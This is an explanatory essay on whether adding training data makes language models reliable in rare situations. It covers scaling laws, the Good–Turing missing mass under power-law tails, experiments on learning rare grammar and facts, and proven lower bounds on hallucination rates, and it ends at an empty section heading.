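# Whether More Training Data Can Establish a Language Model's Reliability in Rare Situations

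## What reliability in rare situations means

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents are built on language models. Developers have trained these models on more and more text, and their average performance has improved, often at a rate researchers could predict. People now also want to use them where much of the harm from errors comes in unusual cases, such as a rare disease or a point of law that very few courts have decided. Whether a larger training set makes a model dependable in such cases is a separate question from whether the size of the set gives anyone reason to believe the model is dependable.

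### How a model learns, and what "more data" means

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average penalty over all tokens is called the loss, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss.

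Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what a model can do comes from the prediction stage, and describes the other methods as mostly ways of using what prediction has already produced. A later stage of reinforcement learning trains the model to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this later stage, although loss can forecast how strong a model will be when the prediction stage ends. The finished product can differ greatly from the raw predictor. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's own figures, although the models were released almost three years apart, and attributed the company's progress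 in that period almost entirely to training after the prediction stage.

Scaling data means training a model on more tokens. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), text that developers use twice counts twice, though the repeat may teach less than fresh text would. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and one of Meta's Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion in 2024. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports more than 32 trillion. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language training sets grow 3.7-fold a year.

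The token count doesn't show what the added text is about. Ten trillion more tokens could be more web pages of the usual sort or material that earlier training sets barely contained. DeepSeek enlarged the multilingual part of its training set partly to capture little-documented knowledge from different cultures. This changed the mix of data as well as its volume, so it would be hard to attribute any benefit to volume alone.

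### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average loss from its size, its data and the computation used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models on sets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that where data was the limiting factor, loss was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of tokens. At that rate, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 percent, and ten times the data lowers it by about 20 percent.

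Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version, in which N is the number of parameters:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model could predict. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by its finite training data. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, including 0.16 from the data term. Doubling the data would cut that term by 18 percent but the whole loss by only 1.5 percent.

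Formulas like these let a developer estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it, and the improvement they describe has continued. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their curve shows loss by release date, so it does not isolate the effect of data.

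A scaling law predicts the average loss over tokens, and a rare kind of text has almost no weight in that average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to an unusual subject, and that the model's loss on those tokens is 5, compared with 2 elsewhere. The higher loss on that subject raises the average by only 0.0003. Doubling Chinchilla's training data would change the average by about a hundred times as much. The model could therefore master the subject or learn nothing about it without visibly changing the scaling curve.

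Loss also measures prediction, not success at tasks. Kaplan and colleagues recognized this problem in 2020 and compared it to an economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't reveal which technologies lie behind it. Later work supports their concern, with some qualification. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that among models trained on the same mix of data, those with equal loss had similar capabilities, even when their size or design differed, so loss is informative. But it also found that the relation between loss and a given capability was sometimes unpredictable, and that capabilities did not always improve steadily as loss fell. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in 39 percent of cases. Averaging the loss is part of the problem. The method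 in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses losses on individual tokens as well as a model's past accuracy, and it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44 percent better than formulas based on average loss. A falling average loss is therefore much stronger evidence of improvement across many tasks than of improvement on any particular one.

### How an average hides a rare failure

The same arithmetic governs success and failure in use. Sort everything that users ask of a model into kinds of situation. Let p be the share of queries that belong to a kind, and f the conditional failure rate, meaning the probability of failure once a situation of that kind has arisen. The overall failure rate is then

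F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

with one term for every kind of situation. Average performance is 1 − F. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a formula of this type for families of school mathematics problems: they take the probability of failure on each version of a problem and average over all the versions.

A kind of situation that arises once in every 10,000 queries comes up 100 times in a million. A model that fails all 100 times but answers everything else correctly scores 99.99 percent. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries in every kind of situation also makes about 100 mistakes and scores 99.99 percent. Users can't use this score to judge how reliable a model is in the rare situation, because the first model always fails there and the second is almost always right.

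A low overall failure rate does limit how often a model can fail in a rare situation. The conditional rate f can be at most F divided by p, because no single term can exceed the total. If the overall failure rate is one in a million, a situation that makes up one query in 10,000 can have a conditional failure rate of at most 1 percent. If the overall rate is one in 10,000, the limit is 100 percent, which is no limit. The overall rate therefore tightly constrains failure rates in common situations, but it hardly ever constrains them in rare ones unless it is extraordinarily low and someone has measured it that precisely.

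Each situation's share of queries also depends on where the model is used. If the model that always fails in the rare situation is used in a specialist clinic where that situation makes up one query in a hundred, its score drops from 99.99 to 99 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers call such a difference between the mix of situations in testing and the mix in use a distribution shift. The formula also counts all failures equally, regardless of harm, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a misspelled name. Reliability therefore has to mean a low failure rate in the situations that matter, including the rare ones, rather than just a high average.

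### Three things that people call rare

A situation can be rare in the training data. The result of an election held after developers collected the data is the extreme case, because the training text contains nothing about it, yet it may be among the things users ask about most the next morning. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of knowledge that training text seldom contains, gives a less obvious example. Speakers of Indian languages often type messages in Latin letters, and models handle these messages worse than messages in native script, even when the models seem to understand what the user wants. The survey treats this as a problem of sparse language data, though scarcity may not be the only cause.

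A situation that is rare in use may be common in the training data. A bank's customer-service assistant might be asked for the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy once in a million conversations, but the training data contains a great many copies of that speech, so there is little reason to expect the assistant to get it wrong. Rare diseases are usually rare both in use and in the training data, and Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available models missed about 60 percent of them even when given the relevant signs. A model used in a genetics clinic, however, would encounter these diseases routinely, though they would still be rare in its training data.

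A model can also fail occasionally in common situations. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get different answers. If a model multiplies seven by eight correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, the failure is rare, but the situation is common in both training and use.

Such slips look the same in a score as a consistent failure in a narrow kind of situation. Kim and colleagues separated the two by drawing several answers to each problem and taking the majority answer, which removes most random slips but leaves errors that most of the answers share. The remaining errors clustered, and for one problem about juggling balls, about 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of these, the model had to take 2/7 of 84 and answered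 12 instead of 24.

### Counting in nines

Engineers describe very high success rates by their number of nines. Three nines, or 99.9 percent, means 1,000 failures in a million attempts, while five nines, or 99.999 percent, means 10. Kim and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude difference, but it is a hundredfold difference, or two orders of magnitude. The success rates are close, but the difference adds up over many tasks. If failures are independent, a model with three nines has about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a mistake, compared with about 99 percent for a model with five nines.

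Models that look nearly perfect can still fail at noticeably different rates. Kim and colleagues tested two models that both succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time on one family of problems, and estimated that one failed 254 times per million attempts and the other 614.

A success rate of 99.999%, or "five nines", is an average over all queries, so a model can achieve it and still fail every time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 queries. Such a rate means little without a description of the situations it was measured over.

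### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

It is easy to confuse whether more training data makes a model reliable in a rare situation with whether the amount of data shows that the model is reliable there. The first question is about how the model behaves, regardless of what anyone knows about it, and the second is about what grounds a developer, regulator or user has for relying on it.

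A model can be reliable in a rare situation before anyone has direct evidence that it is. For example, it might have learned a general rule that gives the right advice about a combination of drugs that no training text mentions. Direct evidence would be observations of the model itself acting in that situation or in a justified sample of similar ones. A developer could also establish a low failure rate without adding any training data, by putting an older model with a modest training set through the situation many thousands of times.

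Researchers who formally assess reliability include this dependence on evidence in their measures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability, given the tests so far, that a model will complete its next n tasks without failing. It reports this probability as a range. For the next task alone, the expected values across the four models tested were roughly 0.80 to 0.87, and they fell as n grew.

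For some pairs of model and problem, failures were too rare for Kim and colleagues to detect within a feasible budget. They left those pairs out of their results because the true failure rate might still have been above zero. The models may be flawless on those problems, but the tests did not establish that they are.

A test of a thousand queries drawn from normal use will most likely not include a situation that arises once in 10,000 queries. A larger training set can't guarantee coverage either, because any sample leaves out some share of possible cases, which statisticians call the missing mass. The volume of training data is evidence of reliability in a rare situation only if there is reason to think that more text lowers the failure rate in that situation. Scaling laws by themselves support such a claim only for the average loss.

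## How many rare cases a growing training set still misses

If someone names a rare situation in advance, a large enough training set will almost certainly contain it. As the set grows, it includes some situations for the first time, but text always seems to contain rarer ones, and the combined probability of all the situations still missing can shrink very slowly.

### The chance of missing one situation

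Suppose that a situation appears in a share p of all documents, and that a developer collects n documents independently of one another. Each document lacks the situation with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them lack it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a situation appears in one document per billion, a set of a billion documents has a 37 percent chance of missing it. The chance drops to 5 percent with three billion documents, and to about 1 in 22,000 with ten billion. A developer concerned only with that situation could get it into the training set just by collecting more text.

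The number of documents needed is higher in practice because people copy and quote one another, and a copied document adds to n without adding a chance of finding anything new. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared passages set aside from the Pile, a collection of 334 billion tokens, with the part that developers train on. A quarter of the passages shared a run of 50 tokens with the training part, far more than coincidence would produce. The formula also requires p to be above zero, but p is zero for the side effects of a drug if all the text was written before the drug was invented. Finally, the formula treats a situation as covered if it appears even once. Ten billion documents would contain a one-in-a-billion situation about ten times on average, which may not be enough for a model to learn from.

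If a million different situations each appear on average once in a billion documents, a training set of a billion documents would miss about 368,000 of them, and a set of ten billion would miss about 45. But the larger set would still miss about 99 percent of the situations that appear once in a trillion documents, and there may be far more of those.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The missing mass is the total probability of everything that a sample does not contain, or the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Nobody can calculate it directly, because that would require knowing the probabilities of things no one has observed. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking center. Biologists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation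 of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. The estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. For example, if a clinic has recorded 20 patients, of whom eight had colds, five had back pain, three had migraines, and one each had shingles, gout, malaria and scurvy, then four diagnoses appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not yet in the records is therefore 4/20, or 20 percent.

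This works because a record drawn at random from the 20 can stand in for the next record. Its diagnosis is missing from the other 19 only if it is a singleton, which has a probability of 4/20. This estimates the missing mass of a sample of 19 rather than 20, a small bias that hardly matters in large samples. The estimate doesn't show which diagnoses are missing or how many there are. A missing mass of 20 percent could be one fairly common disease that the clinic happened not to see, or thousands of very rare ones.

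Good–Turing works better on some kinds of data than others. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. Good–Turing fails, for example, when each item is a fixed fraction as common as the one before it, so that frequencies fall quickly. It works on heavy-tailed data, where rare items together make up a large share of the total. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that for power laws, Good–Turing's error shrinks at the best possible rate even when the exponent is unknown. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so the method is reasonable for text.

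*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) applied the estimate to part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Even after 10 million samples of sequences of three or more words or tokens, there was still a substantial chance that the next sequence would be new. Merrill and colleagues checked novelty directly by searching the whole Pile for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was collected. The Pile's 334 billion tokens did not include 5 percent of the two-token sequences in this later text, or 98 percent of the ten-token sequences.

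### Why the total falls so slowly

In a power law, the probability of the item with frequency rank i is

p_i = Z / i^α

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 2, the tenth most common item is a hundredth as common as the first. With α = 1.1 it is about a thirteenth as common, which leaves much more weight for the items further down.

A rough argument gives the rate at which the unseen share falls. An item has probably turned up in a sample of size m once its expected count, m × p_i, reaches about 1. This holds for ranks up to about R = (Zm)^(1/α). Most items beyond R are still unseen, and for α above 1 their probabilities add up to about Z × R^(1 − α) / (α − 1). Substituting the value of R makes this total proportional to

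m^(1/α − 1)

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, derive the full expression for the singleton rate using mathematics from the 1950s and 1960s. For large m, the expected rate is (1/α) × Z^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α) × m^(1/α − 1), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(1 − 1/α) depends only on α. The missing mass falls equally fast, because the expected singleton rate in a sample of m items equals the expected missing mass in a sample of m − 1.

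Cutting the missing mass to a tenth therefore takes 10^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data. The full expression also gives the share that remains unseen at a particular sample size:

| Exponent α | Data needed for a tenfold reduction | Unseen after a billion draws | Unseen after a trillion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 0.002% | 0.00007% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 1.1 | 100 billion times (10^11) | 17% | 9% |

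At α = 1.1, increasing the sample from a billion draws to a trillion only about halves the unseen share. The chance of missing any particular item chosen in advance still falls exponentially as the sample grows. The unseen share falls slowly because the supply of rarer items is endless, so some are always still unseen.

The endless supply of items is an idealization. If the list of possible items is finite, a large enough sample contains them all, and the missing mass drops to zero. In Cao and colleagues' simulations with finite lists, the singleton rate fell at close to the predicted speed until the sample was about a third as large as the list. An exponent of 1 or less is possible only with a finite list, because the probabilities on an endless list would add up to infinity.

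### A test on real models

Cao and colleagues used this mathematics to explain why generated text tends to drift off course. A language model continues from the tokens it has already generated, so one odd token can spoil what follows. In their simplified setup, training consists of counting m tokens drawn from a power law. The model then generates text by drawing tokens according to those counts. If it draws a token that it saw only once in training, every later token comes from a more random distribution. The chance of this happening at each step is the singleton rate, so the drift should shrink in proportion to m^(1/α − 1) as the training data grows.

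They measured the drift in real models by comparing two numbers. The first is entropy, the average negative log probability a model gives to each token it generates, which is high when its choices are close to random. The second is the model's loss on text written by people. The two should match, and the gap between them is the model's calibration error. In the models they tested, entropy rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

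The experiment covered four families of models, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with sizes from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of 5,000 texts from each of three data sets and continued them, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The researchers estimated α for each data set from its 5,000 most common tokens. They then compared the predicted exponent, 1/α − 1, with the exponent at which calibration error changed with model size:

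| Data set | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.13 means that a model ten times larger has a calibration error about 26 percent lower, and an exponent of −0.35 means that the error is about 55 percent lower. Drift in code therefore improved faster than drift in prose, as the theory predicts. The theory fits the results for prose less closely. It predicts that drift on Wikipedia articles would get slightly worse with scale, but the newer models improved there as much as they did on stories. That prediction uses an α of 0.918, which is outside the range where the derivation holds. The evidence for the theory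 is mainly one contrast, between prose and code, and Cao and colleagues ask for tests on more data sets. They suspect that the newer families did better because the mix of training text changed, but most of the developers have not published the details.

The fitted exponents also describe the effect of model size, but the theory is about the amount of data. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that developers increase both in proportion. They don't always do so. For example, the Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, whatever their size.

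The larger limitation is that drift is only indirect evidence about rare situations. The experiment didn't test whether models handle unusual cases correctly, such as diagnosing a rare disease. The power law was fitted to single tokens, so extending it to situations assumes that ideas are distributed much as tokens are. Drift can also disappear without a model learning anything new. Making a model choose likely tokens more often reduced its entropy, and so did instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw predictor into an assistant. Some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The study makes it more plausible that problems caused by rare items fade slowly in prose, but we can't use it to estimate a failure rate for any of them.

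### An earlier test with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues studied rare text itself. The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a model's estimate of it is too low. They therefore made an artificial language in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. To do this, they trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the text it generated as the language. They then trained other models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

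The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, most severely for the rarest ones. Much of the missing probability went to garbled strings, which the researchers made by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. One model's error on its training sentences, rare and common alike, nearly disappeared after about five passes through them, so the problem was confined to sentences the model had not seen.

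LeBrun and colleagues trained three models on an artificial language, using 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all. As the training data grew, the error fell at first and then leveled off, but the models still underestimated the probability of rare sentences. Models first trained on ordinary text showed the same pattern.

These models were small and trained on little data by today's standards, and each kept a fixed size while its data grew, so the experiment can't show where a far larger model trained on trillions of tokens would level off. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial language probably has less structure than a real one, though they expected this to make their models' task easier. Giving a sentence a low probability is also different from giving a wrong answer, since a model might rarely bring up an unusual drug interaction unprompted and still describe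 it correctly when a doctor asks.

### When one rule covers many cases

Counting unseen items greatly overstates the problem when a model has learned a general procedure, because the model then doesn't have to see an item in training to handle it. There are 810 billion ways to multiply one six-digit number by another, and a training set is unlikely to contain more than a small fraction of them. A model that has learned the procedure for multiplication can still do them all.

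Counts of unseen text also overstate how many rare cases a training set misses. Almost every ten-token sequence that people write may be new, but a sentence with new wording can have familiar content. A model can also write sequences that are missing from its training data, although the new text can be wrong. When Merrill and colleagues let the largest Pythia model write freely, 93 percent of its ten-token sequences were absent from its training data. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) had already found that most sequences of five or more words from smaller models were new.

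If general rules let a model handle 90 percent of the missing mass, only a tenth remains. At α = 1.1, the same reduction would otherwise take 10^11 times the data. But if the rules cover 90 percent at every training set size, the remainder still shrinks just as slowly as before when data is added. It shrinks faster only if the model covers a larger share of unseen cases as its training set grows.

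Researchers can test how much a model learns without direct examples by deleting a grammatical construction from its training text and checking whether the model still learns it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural. They found 2,448 examples in a set of 100 million words, about 0.02 percent of its utterances. Models trained on the full set picked the correct form over four corrupted ones about 70 percent of the time. Models trained with every detected example deleted still did so 47 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. Further deletions suggested that the models had learned the construction partly from related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need". Still, 47 percent is far from reliable, and including the direct examples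 raised accuracy by about 23 points.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, widened the search to 15 grammatical patterns. They estimated how much each training sentence affected a model's grasp of a pattern and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences. Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7 percent of these. They then deleted 60,000 influential sentences that were not direct examples and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they deleted a similar group of random sentences. The models therefore learned the patterns partly from related text, at least in the case of small models trained on Wikipedia.

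Results from larger training sets are less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without direct examples of four patterns. For three of the patterns, removing the examples from the two largest sets lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing or below. One test used words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens scored 86 percent with the examples and 54 percent without them, where guessing would score 50 percent. A smaller model trained on 68 million tokens without the examples scored 18 percent, so more text and a larger model together helped but did not make up for the missing examples. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns they expected to depend on specific examples, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of the earlier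 experiments.

The mix of training text may matter as well as the amount. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) suggests that for a rare construction such as the contraction "wanna", the prominence of the relevant evidence in the training text may matter more than the number of related sentences.

Arbitrary facts should best fit the assumption that rare cases are learned one by one, since no general rule reveals where a minor politician was born. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research finding that larger models recall rarer facts, but they still have to learn each one. Surprisingly, when Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 5.6 billion tokens of general text, deleting the sentences that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, from 18.8 percent.

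The loss was much larger than this small net change. The model with the full text knew roughly 113 of the 601 facts, and the model without the supporting sentences failed on 52 of those. Nearly half of the facts that the full model knew therefore depended on the deleted sentences. The second model may have got some of the others right through lucky guesses or mentions that the deletion missed. It also got about 30 facts right that the first model had missed, which offset much of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the multiple-choice test. For example, once the sentences about Warsaw were gone, Warsaw was no longer a competing answer to Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

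## How accuracy falls on what the training data barely covers

A model can learn a stranger's date of birth only from text that states it, because no rule predicts it. For facts like this, researchers have proved a lower limit on how often a model trained only to predict text will be wrong, which depends on how many of the facts appear just once in the training text. Experiments on real models are consistent with this, as accuracy rises slowly when a fact appears in more documents. A model can avoid many of these errors by declining to answer or by looking the fact up, but neither remedy works by adding training data.

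### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates in a deliberately favorable setting. Every training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training text shows whether an unseen statement is true. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday.

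The proof concerns models that are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each statement in some group a probability of one in a million, those statements appear in real text one time in a million on average. Training a model to predict text pushes it toward calibration because probabilities that don't match real frequencies raise its loss. The calibration error that Cao and colleagues measured is a different quantity, based on single tokens.

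Suppose that 20 percent of the posts people write contain a fact missing from the training set. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly 20 percent of its probability for statements it has not seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, since Alexa Wilkins ate one lunch that day and could have eaten thousands of others. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

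hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the singleton rate stands in for the missing mass. With a billion documents, the last term is only about 0.02 percent. The third term is also tiny if there are far more ways to be wrong than right.

The lower bound on how often a calibrated model invents facts is high for some kinds of fact and close to zero for others. If half of all posts about people's lunches contained a fact that appeared nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of its own statements about lunches. But the title of a research article usually appears in several places, such as its author's website and indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause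 of invented references.

### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can say they don't know. It did this by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Suppose half of the statements in a test are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from a list of E plausible ones. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as rejected otherwise.

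If the model accepts 10 percent of the falsehoods on the list, it must also generate falsehoods at least 10 percent of the time, because each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E. Rejecting valid statements also implies generating falsehoods. If 10 percent of real text falls at or below the threshold, about 10 percent of a calibrated model's output must fall there too. Most of that output must be false, because there are relatively few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E.

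The model's error rate is therefore at least the sum of these two percentages, apart from small corrections. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so the classification error is half of that sum. This is where the factor of two comes from:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after the prediction stage. If the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the model's loss, and a sufficiently flexible model would normally learn to do this.

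Birthdays show what follows. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. For someone whose birthday the training data doesn't mention, a model can do little better than chance at judging dates, so its classification error is near one half and its generation error is near 100 percent. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from the prediction stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

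generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the corrections take away about one percentage point, which leaves a lower limit of about 19 percent. With only a million examples, the term with the square root would take away almost 12 points by itself. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate is no more than slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher limit for these facts.

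More text lowers this limit only as fast as it lowers the singleton rate, which can fall very slowly.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute some other errors to a poor model rather than a lack of information. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

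### Whether enough data escapes the limit

The 2024 bound relies on two assumptions about unseen statements. All of them are equally likely to be true, and all of them have the same expected frequency in real text. Kalai and Vempala also proved a version without the assumption about frequency, but in that version one of the subtracted terms grows with the training set. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, write this term as

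K × (n + 1) / (r × U)

where K is the largest possible number of true statements, U is the number of statements missing from the training data, and r is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If U is a million times K and r is 1 percent, the term reaches 1 at about 10,000 documents. Beyond that point the bound guarantees nothing, which left open the possibility that a large enough training set could eliminate hallucinations.

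Das and Srivastava removed the dependence on n without bringing back the assumption about frequency. They start from the innovation rate, the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. At most K of the U unseen statements can be true, and the model can't tell which, so each has a chance of at most K/U of being true. With probability at least 1 − r, then,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(r × U))

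With the numbers above, at least 99.99 percent of what the model adds to its training data would be false. Distributing its probability differently wouldn't help. If the probability is spread over many unseen statements, most of it falls on false ones, and if it is concentrated on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

The result is weaker when Das and Srivastava express it through the missing mass, because the limit becomes roughly the missing mass divided by K + 1, less small corrections and the miscalibration. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20 percent, this comes to 0.00002 percent. The proof therefore shows that a large training set isn't enough to bring hallucinations to zero, but it doesn't show that they remain common.

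The assumption that unseen statements follow no pattern also matters a great deal. Most of the ten-token sequences that Merrill and colleagues' Pythia model wrote were new, but that doesn't make most of its text false. Das and Srivastava tested a case in which text could be new without being false, using simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and larger language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this check closely followed the innovation rate. But models this simple tend to write nonsense when they depart from their training text, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether modern language models behave the same way.

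### Patterns and abstention

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, so the bounds don't apply to such facts. How well models apply learned rules to new problems is a separate question.

A model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, because its outputs don't have the frequencies of ordinary text. The limit is therefore unavoidable only for models trained only to predict text. Later training can trade some calibration for fewer false statements, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

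Developers have had little incentive to teach models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks gave no credit for that answer, while the tenth could give partial credit. On such tests, a guess can only raise the score. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain and score zero.

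A model that declines to answer avoids making a false statement but doesn't supply the missing fact. If a doctor asks for the dose of an unusual drug and the model declines, whether it counts as reliable depends on whether the doctor has time to look elsewhere.

### What no training set can supply

Sometimes a model lacks information that no amount of earlier text could provide. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes this limit with a reliability ceiling:

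R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Y is the correct output and X is the input. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Suppose a drug comes in eight equally common doses, or 3 bits of uncertainty, and a doctor's question rules out all but two. The question removes 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is two thirds. The ceiling measures the share of uncertainty removed, while the accuracy of a model choosing between the two remaining doses would be one half. If the choice depends on the patient's weight and the question omits it, a bigger training set won't help, because no existing text records what this patient weighs today. Majumdar calls this part of the shortfall resolvable, since someone can add the weight to the prompt. Another part is subjective and can't be resolved, for example when readers disagree about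 which ending suits a story.

The proof rests on a general theorem that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't reveal. The formula needs some care with arbitrary facts, such as a named person's date of birth. Only one date is correct, so the ceiling could be 100 percent even if no training document gave it. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as absent from the input, but training text that contains the fact can supply it. If neither the prompt nor the training text contains any trace of the date, the model can only guess.

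### How accuracy changes with the number of documents

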